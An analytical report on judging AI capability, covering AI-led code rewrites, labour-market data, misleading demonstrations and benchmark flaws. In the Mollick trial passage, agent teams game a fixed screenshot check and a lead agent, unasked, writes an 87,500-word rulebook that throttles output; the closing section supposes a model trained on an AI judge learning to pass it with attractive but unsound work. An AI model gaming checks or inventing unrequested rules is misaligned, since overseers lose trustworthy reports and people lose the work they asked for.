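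GitHub, a service that stores and manages software projects, similarly used AI agents to rewrite the program that runs its coding assistant, Copilot. It promoted the project on X as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) called that true in a narrow sense. Agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000, and one engineer, Stephen Toub, led the work. But teammates reviewed it and built the connections that other software needs, and no human read all of the new code. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub replaced the old program piece by piece, in 128 sets of changes, while continuing to release new versions.

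*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub, who thought that the job would once have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two". This and Sumner's estimate are guesses about projects that nobody carried out by hand, but they are not obviously too high. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months could take more than two years, because engineers kept adding features to the old program and then had to add them to the new one too. A rewrite that takes 11 days mostly avoids this problem.

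More companies are now using AI to rewrite their codebases. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) also lists Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that AI has changed the economics of such projects. Nobody can work out a success rate from these cases, because companies are more likely to publicise a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned. But the cases do show that AI can carry out software projects of a size that few people would have expected a year earlier, as long as an engineer sets the direction and there is a good way to check the result.

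### How much of the working day involves AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Another study involving Gallup put weekly use at 28% (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). People can therefore make AI use seem common or rare by choosing which figure to cite.

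How many working hours AI takes up and saves is more informative than how many people use it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7% six months earlier. But AI use took up only 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of those hours. For workers who used AI, the saving averaged about two hours in a 40-hour week. That is useful, but far less than workers would save if AI could do their whole jobs.

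This estimate is rough because people can misjudge how much time AI saves them, as software developers did in a trial by the research organisation METR. It also predates GPT-6 Astra and the general release of Claude Fable 5. But Kemp's findings on what people do with AI are consistent with the estimate. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. Many of them seem to have given AI only parts of their jobs.

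Users also say that AI makes them faster and more creative, but Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that they were more likely than other workers to have good jobs already. If they are more productive or better paid, AI may not be the reason.

AI has had little effect on company profits. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Even a small effect would count, so this gives little support to the idea that AI is already doing whole jobs in most companies. But some real gains don't show up in profits. If every accounting firm prepares returns in half the time, competition may push down the price of a return, and clients will get most of the benefit. Employees may also use the time they save to do better work or to go home earlier.

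### Missing white-collar jobs

Employment figures are a stronger hint that something has changed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report on office careers by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

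The shortfall is less than 5% of the white-collar jobs that the old trend predicts, and it would be smaller if office employment was going to grow more slowly in the 2020s anyway. The researchers also warned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The organisations behind the report are also not neutral about AI. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that the partners of RAISE US include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and that the group aims to prepare for an economy that AI increasingly automates.

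AI is unlikely to have started the decline in white-collar jobs. According to Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), the main white-collar industries have been losing jobs since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Chatbots could do little office work without help at that time, and even in late 2025 agents failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI could explain more of the recent losses than of the early ones.

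Figures on entry-level jobs come closer to isolating the effect of AI because they compare industries. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings that were entry-level was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, the share hardly changed. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce this pattern, but it could also arise if the same industries had hired too many beginners during the boom. If AI is the cause, it may be because beginners do much of the routine work, and firms may stop recruiting them once senior staff can use AI to do it.

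In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) matched 321 occupations with records of what people use Claude for. They then compared changes in wages and employment between occupations with heavy and light AI use, which removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the heavy-use occupations, but they did not detect any effect on employment. They concluded that companies were keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

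That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In this comparison, anything else that hurt heavy-use occupations more than others after 2023 would look like an effect of AI. The fall in wage growth was largest among service workers, at 24.3%, while top earners showed no significant effect. This pattern would be unexpected if AI were mainly replacing highly paid professionals. The data end in 2025, so the study cannot rule out job losses from the much stronger models of 2026.

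### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. This figure is based on the reasons employers gave, so it doesn't measure how many people AI has replaced. A company that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, has to explain its layoffs to investors. Citing efficiency gains from AI sounds better than admitting a mistake, and nobody outside the company can easily check whether the explanation is true.

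Layoffs often have no single reason. The Burning Glass Institute described white-collar employers as correcting overhiring, streamlining operations and automating work at the same time. A manager who cuts 200 jobs for all these reasons can truthfully cite whichever sounds best. Some employers may also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work soon, or to pay for AI. AI does cause those layoffs, but they reflect managers' beliefs about what it can do, which may be wrong.

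The count can also be too low. An employer that fears a backlash from staff or customers may not mention AI. If the Burning Glass researchers are right that the missing workers were never hired, most of the effect will not appear in layoff announcements.

A layoff would be much better evidence of AI's ability if the company said which tasks the AI had taken over and let outsiders see the results. Suppose an insurer lays off 300 claims handlers and says AI has replaced them. If a year later it settles as many claims as before, with no more errors or complaints, and has not hired contractors to fill in, the AI is probably doing most of that work. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement alone whether claims were piling up.

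### From economic effects to ability

Businesses can be slow to adopt something that works, so limited use of AI doesn't by itself show that AI companies overstate what it can do, as critics sometimes argue. Before an accounting firm lets AI prepare its returns, it may have to connect the AI to its own software, get clients' permission to share their records, find out whether its insurance covers the AI's mistakes, and retrain people who are busy until the tax season ends. None of this depends much on how good the AI is. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) therefore treat what automation could do separately from how far companies adopt it in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report. They estimate that between 6 million and 16 million US workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs, depending on how fast adoption goes and how it affects the demand for labour.

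Surveys also lag behind the models. Workers surveyed about AI in May 2026 described the tools they had then, while Sumner was using a model the public could not yet buy. Low adoption in May is therefore weak evidence about what AI could do by December.

Still, slow adoption is some evidence that AI cannot yet do whole jobs unsupervised. An AI that could do so for much less than a salary would be very profitable, and new firms with no old software or habits could build themselves around it. The longer such firms fail to appear, the less plausible delay becomes as an explanation. Software companies also face fewer obstacles to adopting AI. Habit and paperwork cannot be the main reason that engineers at GitHub and Bun still directed and checked the AI's work, because both companies had expert staff, their own code, good tests and a strong incentive to show what AI could do.

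AI companies' high revenue doesn't prove that their products are replacing workers, as the two rewrites show. Sumner wrote that without AI, the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing its bugs one by one. GitHub introduced *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) by saying that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Together the two projects used about $285,000 worth of AI on work that, by these accounts, nobody would otherwise have paid people to do. Ordinary subscriptions can also add revenue without replacing anyone, as when an accounting firm buys one for each of its 50 accountants and keeps them all.

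## Why can a good demonstration mislead?

Outsiders could check part of the Bun port because people were already using the result. More often, people judge AI from a video, a screenshot or someone's account of one impressive piece of work. Such a demonstration can be genuine and still mislead people about how often the system succeeds and how much help it had.

### How a true video gives a false impression

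Suppose a company wants to show that its agent can prepare tax returns. Its staff choose a client with one employer and no investments, because a complicated return would take too long to explain on screen. They run the agent ten times and show only the best run. Before filming, an engineer scanned the client's papers, named the files clearly and wrote two pages of instructions, none of which appears in the video. An editor cuts forty minutes of waiting and a moment when the agent got stuck on a login page and somebody typed in a code. The finished return looks like an accountant's, so few viewers will wonder whether the client is entitled to the tax credit on the second page. The video ends long before the tax office might question the credit.

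Nobody in this story has lied, and most of the choices have an innocent reason. But viewers tend to assume that the client was typical, that the run was typical and that the agent worked alone. Suppose the agent correctly completes 80% of simple returns when an engineer has prepared the files, 50% when no one has, and 20% of complicated returns. The video would look the same if the last two figures were zero.

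The return's neat appearance is misleading for a different reason. People who hand in tidy, well-formatted work have usually taken care over the contents too, but language models produce tidy work whether or not the contents are right, as with the attractive bathroom picture that had no proper 3D model behind it.

### The arithmetic of picking successes

An agent that succeeds on 20% of tries has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so a company can probably record a successful demonstration in an afternoon. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of success in all *k* tries, called pass^k, is *p*^*k*. One success is enough for a video, but an accounting firm with 300 clients needs the agent to succeed nearly every time.

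| Chance of success on each try | At least one success in ten tries | Ten successes in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Practically never |
| 20% | 89% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Practically always | 35% |
| 99% | Practically always | 90% |

An agent that works half the time and one that works 99% of the time will both almost certainly produce a good video within ten tries. A customer can therefore learn very little from the video about which agent they would be buying.

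These figures assume that the tries are independent. If the agent always fails on the same kinds of return, rerunning it on one of them won't produce a success, but trying ten returns of different kinds probably still would. Choosing a task the agent can do can therefore mislead an audience in the same way as choosing a successful attempt. It is also harder to notice, because the presenter can truthfully say that the agent got it right the first time.

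Selection also happens when nobody intends it. If 1,000 people each try something that works 1% of the time, about ten will succeed, and each can honestly post that they tried it once and it worked. The other 990 or so failures are much less interesting to write about. Someone who sees only the ten posts can't tell this from a case where ten people tried and all of them succeeded.

Short demonstrations also hide how errors add up over longer work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a fifty-step job with no mistakes only 61% of the time, unless it catches its own errors. If it finds and repairs half of them, the figure rises to 78%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to 95%. An agent that can check its work well can therefore do much longer jobs than its error rate on single steps would suggest.

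### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two kinds of success differ in current models. They gave 18 models 544 questions that require no expertise. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change the details but need the same skill. Every model answered every question six times, and the researchers used those answers to calculate how often it would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

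The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to get all 16 answers right, they averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, fell from 93.4% to 73.7%.

The drop is smaller than it would be if errors were independent. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 out of 16 only about 61% of the time. The top models do better because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four, so repeating a question rarely changed the outcome. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions on which its answers varied.

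Users can plan around an error that recurs every time only if they have found it. When one of the twelve best models made any error in a group, it usually missed only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which produced 78 wrong answers, while the other three produced 11 in total. Somebody could film a genuine demonstration of a model performing almost faultlessly on any of those three questions, or performing badly on the fourth.

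A model's settings also affect its reliability. When the researchers reduced how much GPT-6.2 Astra reasoned before answering, its single-try score fell from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its score for 16 correct answers fell much further, from 92.4% to 74.3%. A customer who uses a cheaper setting than the demonstration did might not notice the difference until they have relied on the model for a while.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the 86% does not estimate how well AI handles everyday questions. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the result matters more for work that depends on looking at pictures than for drafting letters. A single human rater got 90.8% of the original questions right in one attempt, a lower score than the top models got on the full set. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same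 question four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

### Three older demonstrations

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the AI seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw. Google later told Bloomberg that its staff had used still frames from the footage and typed their prompts. In one scene, Gemini appears to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures. According to Google's own account of how it made the video, the prompt contained pictures of all three gestures and a hint that they were part of a game. The video's description did disclose that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers. Gemini could name the game from three pictures and a hint, but viewers thought they were seeing it follow live video without a hint, which is much harder.

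The start-up Cognition launched Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, in March 2024. One of its videos showed Devin doing a paid job from Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs a YouTube channel, reviewed the job and pointed out that the client had asked for instructions for running a program on a cloud server, but Devin had not supplied them. Some of the bugs Devin fixed on screen were in code it had written itself.

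Answer.AI, a small research lab, used Devin for about a month and published the results in January 2025. Of 20 tasks, 14 failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive. The team could not predict which tasks would succeed, and Devin spent more than a day on one of them attempting something that the hosting service did not allow. At a 15% success rate, a company that tried ten jobs would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one success to film. Nobody outside Cognition, Devin's maker, knows how it chose its examples.

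Elon Musk's January 2024 video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt left out a more basic fact, that a person was controlling the robot remotely. Viewers noticed a human hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's. Musk then added that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. The video was good evidence that the robot's hands could handle cloth, but it was no evidence that its software could decide how to. None of these three cases shows what the products can do now, but a demonstration of a better model could just as easily leave out the same information.

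### A browser that would not build

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, announced that its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch, writing more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". His post had more than six million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Cursor also published the code and a short video of the browser, but no instructions for running it.

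Two days after the announcement, an anonymous programmer, embedding-shapes (2026), reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that attempts to build the browser failed with 34 errors. The programmer checked the last 100 saved changes to the code, found none that would build cleanly, and concluded that the program had apparently never been able to run.

That conclusion was too strong. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison followed them and got a working browser window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's home page was legible, although a huge plus sign appeared beside the search button. Willison was impressed, partly because such obvious faults showed that the agents had not just wrapped an existing browser.

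Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, later explained some of the discrepancy to Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. At its peak the system ran about 2,000 agents at once, and Lin let them leave small errors in the code for others to fix, because requiring every change to be perfect would have slowed the work. Anyone who downloaded the code at a random moment was therefore likely to get a broken version. The agents had also switched off JavaScript, which many websites need, because their own version of it was unfinished. They had used an existing library for part of the page layout, since Lin's instructions had not specified which parts to write themselves.

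Nobody steered the agents during a run, so the claim that they worked for a week without human intervention seems fair. But people had designed the system that divided up the work, and the experiment was about that system. Lin said that Cursor never meant to produce a usable browser, and another Cursor engineer told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Few people who saw "kind of works" on X would have known this.

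*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, who had been infuriated by Cursor's announcement, then spent three days directing a single agent to write a browser. The agent wrote it in 20,000 lines with no outside Rust libraries. The browser could display web pages, and Willison could download and run it. This was clearer evidence of what AI could do than Cursor's original announcement. It also suggests that a million lines of code was a poor measure of the achievement.

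### A compiler that passed its tests

Anthropic's demonstration a few weeks later came with much more information. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C in two weeks, for just under $20,000. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. This one was 100,000 lines long, could build the core of the Linux operating system, and passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

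Carlini did not direct the agents as they worked, but he put most of his effort into the tests and other software around them. When the agents moved on to compiling Linux, all 16 kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different set of the remaining files. He also reported that the agents' compiler produced slow programs and needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and that the demonstration video had used GCC's tools for the last steps of turning code into a program.

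harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes an attempt to build Linux with the compiler three days after the announcement. The compiler translated all 2,844 files without an error, but the results would not link together into a working system. Carlini's use of GCC's tools for linking may explain why he got further. The same tester also built SQLite, a widely used database program. It gave correct answers but ran 737 times slower than a version built by GCC with optimisation turned off, taking more than two hours to finish a set of operations that took the GCC version 10 seconds.

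The 737 figure also depends on which operations are counted. One of the 42 operations took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total time, while simple ones were only one to seven times slower. A critic could accurately quote the 737 and a supporter the results for simple operations. Anyone who wanted to use the compiler would need to know which kind of operation their program relied on.

Wrong answers are harder to notice than slow programs. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools for testing compilers, looked for cases in which the compiler silently produced a program that gave wrong answers. An earlier test with two of the group's tools had found this fault in 14 of 101 randomly generated programs with one tool and 5 of 101 with the other. A video would not reveal the fault, because the faulty program runs normally and prints a plausible number, and the 99% pass rate had not revealed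 it either.

Regehr then gave each fault to another AI agent, OpenAI's Codex, and asked it to fix the compiler. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new random programs from each tool exposed no further wrong answers. Regehr had half expected clumsy patches that would make things worse. He thinks many programmers could not write a compiler this capable in six months, but that for people who work on production compilers it "isn't even a useful prototype". Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, was generally impressed.

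### Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

The trials behind Mollick's phrase "Jagged AGI", from November 2026, used a far stronger model. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and it used only code to make a video with a twist ending. He also asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lit keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six games for it.

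Both results came from the first attempt, which makes them better evidence than the best of ten attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success at each would manage both only 4% of the time. But Mollick picked the challenges and decided which to write about, and he does not say how many things he tried. Few readers can run their own tests. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called Mollick's post a convincing demonstration but could not afford to run Fable long enough to test any of it.

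For a harder test, Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales staff about park and water projects before local governments asked for bids. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties, produced the first issues, set prices, and wrote a marketing plan. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of his MBA students at the end of a semester.

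Fable then asked whether it could start sending requests for public records to local governments. Mollick told it to produce only a demo because he worried that the business would charge customers for a poor product. The trial showed that Fable could write a good business plan and prepare sample issues. It did not show whether any sales representatives would pay for the newsletter, or whether its tips would still be accurate in the sixth month. Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick is clear about all this, but someone who retells the story as "AI launched a business" would be claiming a result that the trial never produced.

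In other trials, the work looked better at first than on closer inspection. Fable rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors. But he found the first version dull, calling it "a brutal slog", and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable needed several rounds of his complaints to produce the site he shared. A visitor to that site would see the scholarship and the design but could not tell how much of the taste was Mollick's.

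He also asked for an original research paper. On a first reading, he thought it was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, according to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of his post. But each time one of its AI critics raised an objection, Fable added another analysis and removed nothing, and the paper grew to 182 pages.

The problems were most revealing in the longest trial, in which Mollick had Fable lead teams of agents in building 3D worlds entirely from code, such as a denim valley with a mile-long zip. They made 328 worlds in two days, but the quality was uneven, and three of the worlds were versions of the same idea, animals circling in a vortex. He told them to stop adding worlds and polish the ones they had. The agents decided that a new version of a world had to beat the old one in 12 fixed screenshots, and teams began improving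 only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned the practice and, without being asked, wrote a rulebook that grew to 204 sections and 87,500 words over 12 days.

By then a new world took about a day to approve, and output had fallen from hundreds a day to around ten. Mollick had Fable set up a second team of agents to act as consultants. Their report was too dense for him to read closely, but production recovered to more than 30 a day with most of the quality checks still in place. The agents had been reviewing one another's work throughout, but none had checked whether the reviewing itself had become excessive. These problems took days to appear and could not be seen in any single world, so a demonstration that ended after the first afternoon would have missed them.

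### What one success proves

A genuine demonstration proves that AI can do a task, at least with that model, setup and amount of help. For some work, one success is enough. 凤凰网 reports that about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours, with almost no human help, to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check step by step. Anthropic's first attempt had taken 11 days and needed guidance from researchers. Once a computer has verified the proof, earlier failures don't matter and the agents don't need to repeat the work. In accounting, one success isn't enough, because each client needs a correct return.

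A demonstration can also give early warning of what will soon be routine. Carlini built the compiler to find out what models could barely do, so that people could prepare for what later models would do reliably. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large, real program. Opus 4.6's compiler could build Linux, though it had the faults that outsiders found. Anyone who dismissed the February result because of those faults would have been badly prepared for the Bun port in May.

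## What do benchmark scores say about work?

Benchmarks count failures as well as successes, so a developer can't get a high score by showing only a model's best attempts, as it could in a demonstration. But even an accurate score can mislead people about how well a model would do at work. The problems or their answers may have been in the model's training data, and automatic tests may reject good work or accept bad work. People who design benchmarks also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and AI developers can train a model on tasks very similar to those in the benchmark.

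### SWE-bench Verified

From 2024 until early 2026, AI companies routinely quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each gives the model a report of a bug or missing feature that programmers have since dealt with, along with the code from before their fix. The model must write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else, and it must pass all of them.

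This is close to programmers' daily work. In creating the benchmark, OpenAI tried to make it fair by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older collection and keeping only the sound ones. But in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

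One reason was bad tests. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to audit 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests would run only if the fix contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. Another problem described one bug, but its tests also checked for fixes to two others.

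OpenAI audited only the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem but none of these would score about 84%. The record was already 80.9%, so a better model had little room to score higher by programming well.

A model could still score well by remembering the answers. This can happen when a test's problems or solutions were in the training data, which researchers call contamination. The 12 projects and their fixes are public. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the ID number of one problem, the model reproduced the bug report and the original programmer's fix word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 also recalled fixes in detail. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.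 In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required, which it seemed to know from the project's later release notes.

Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record had risen in the previous six months. Some of the 31 may have been good guesses. A model that has already seen the problems may also be able to solve them unaided, but we can no longer tell from its score.

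OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten of those 80 points must have come from broken tasks. But broken tasks can account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 27 points must have come from sound ones.

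Testers can reduce contamination by keeping problems secret. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers of the ARC puzzles report record scores only on unpublished sets of tasks. Testers can also use something new. Epoch AI's researchers had models play the video game Slay the Spire, which people have been writing about for almost a decade, and then its sequel, which came out in 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Astra evidently did not depend on having read about the older game.

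### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code can pass every test and still duplicate something that already exists, ignore the project's conventions or be so convoluted that the next programmer can't safely change it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into an open-source project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

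Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers helped write the tasks and grading criteria, which took about 40 hours a task. The criteria cover code quality as well as whether the code works. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a second generation in October, with larger tasks from more projects, including security patches and changes that make a program faster. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion that the maintainers marked as blocking.

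In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model. The score is a weighted total of the criteria, so it does not mean that maintainers would merge half of the model's changes. A model could get about 50% by writing perfect code half the time and unacceptable code the other half, or by always writing code that meets the blocking criteria but misses half of the rest. A company could use the more consistent model with a good reviewer, but it could use the other only if someone could quickly tell which half of the code to throw away.

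The benchmark also leaves out feedback, which makes real programming easier. A maintainer who dislikes a change usually explains why, and the programmer tries again. Some of the changes that scored zero might have been acceptable after a single comment.

Cognition's October results show how much the choice of tasks matters, even with the same question and the same kind of grading.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
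|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In September, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised SWE-2, Cognition's own model, as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on the older version, at a much lower price. On the new version it fell from third of these six to last. Most of the fall probably reflects harder tasks that the two leaders can often do and the others can't, since Grok, Gemini and Muse Wonder also lost 19 to 23 points, against SWE-2's 26. Cognition may also have tuned the model, deliberately or not, to the kind of task in its older benchmark, which could explain some of the fall. Cognition deserves credit for publishing a result so unflattering to its own product.

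Epoch AI reviews benchmarks and, when it has enough information, grades them as verified or flawed. It now grades *SWE-bench Verified* as flawed; the "Verified" in the name refers to OpenAI's check in 2024. It does not have enough information to grade *FrontierCode 1.1*, and a grade for that version would not settle how good version 2.0 is. In October, Mantell and Stewart announced that Epoch had graded one more benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four. Secrecy probably makes such reviews harder. Hiding a benchmark's tasks keeps them out of training data, but also prevents outsiders from finding a test that requires a function the task description never mentioned.

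### One model, two scores

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 99.9% and 62.7%. Each ARC-AGI-3 task is a small turn-based game without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Scores depend on how few actions the AI needs compared with people.

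The difference came from the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses a long conversation instead of cutting it off. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter, however much ARC Prize let it reason, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, because the model didn't have to work out its plan again before every move.

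OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but it makes sense that the change helped, since an accountant would also work badly if someone took away all but a few brief notes after every line of a tax return.

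The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with a model from Google or Anthropic, because ARC Prize gives every company's model the same simple interface. It is also the score to use for judging whether Astra is an AGI, if one accepts ARC Prize's view that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface. The 99.9% score is more relevant to customers who want to know what Astra can do in OpenAI's products, because those products preserve its reasoning.

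The Next Web's headline about the gap, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The 62.7% came from a harness too, and no harness could have got 99.9% out of a model that was incapable of solving the games. But OpenAI's "99.9%" is also incomplete without the harness named, and a rival's score from the standard harness would look unfairly poor beside it. The newest result needs its harness named too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December, but only with a provider adapter.

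Neither score is strong evidence about jobs. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. OpenAI's GDPval is much closer to office work, but as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted, the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, but companies choose which scores to announce.

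### When AI grades the work

Having people grade AI's work is slow and expensive, so developers often use another AI instead. The Center for AI Safety tested whether this would work for the Remote Labor Index. Its automated judge was an agent that could open both the AI's files and the professional's in the proper applications and compare them.

The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. They then applied the same threshold to two newer models. Of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, the judge passed 43 (17.9%), while human evaluators passed 15 (6.25%). Of Claude Opus 4.8's 240 projects, the judge passed 45 (18.8%), while human evaluators passed 20 (8.33%).

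GPT-5.5's bathroom project shows how such mistakes can happen. An architect would build a 3D model of the room and render the images from it, so that they match the plan. GPT-5.5 instead made its picture with an image generator. To discover this, a grader has to open the 3D file, rotate the model and notice that the picture can't have come from it. That takes skill with professional software, which current agents are weak at using, whether they are doing the work or grading it.

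The judge's threshold had probably worked on the older models because so many of their failures were obvious, such as an empty folder or an eight-second video. As models improve, more of their failures look like successes, and a threshold set on the old failures lets them through. A developer that trained a model to score well with such a judge could make the problem worse, since the model might learn to produce attractive pictures instead of sound plans.

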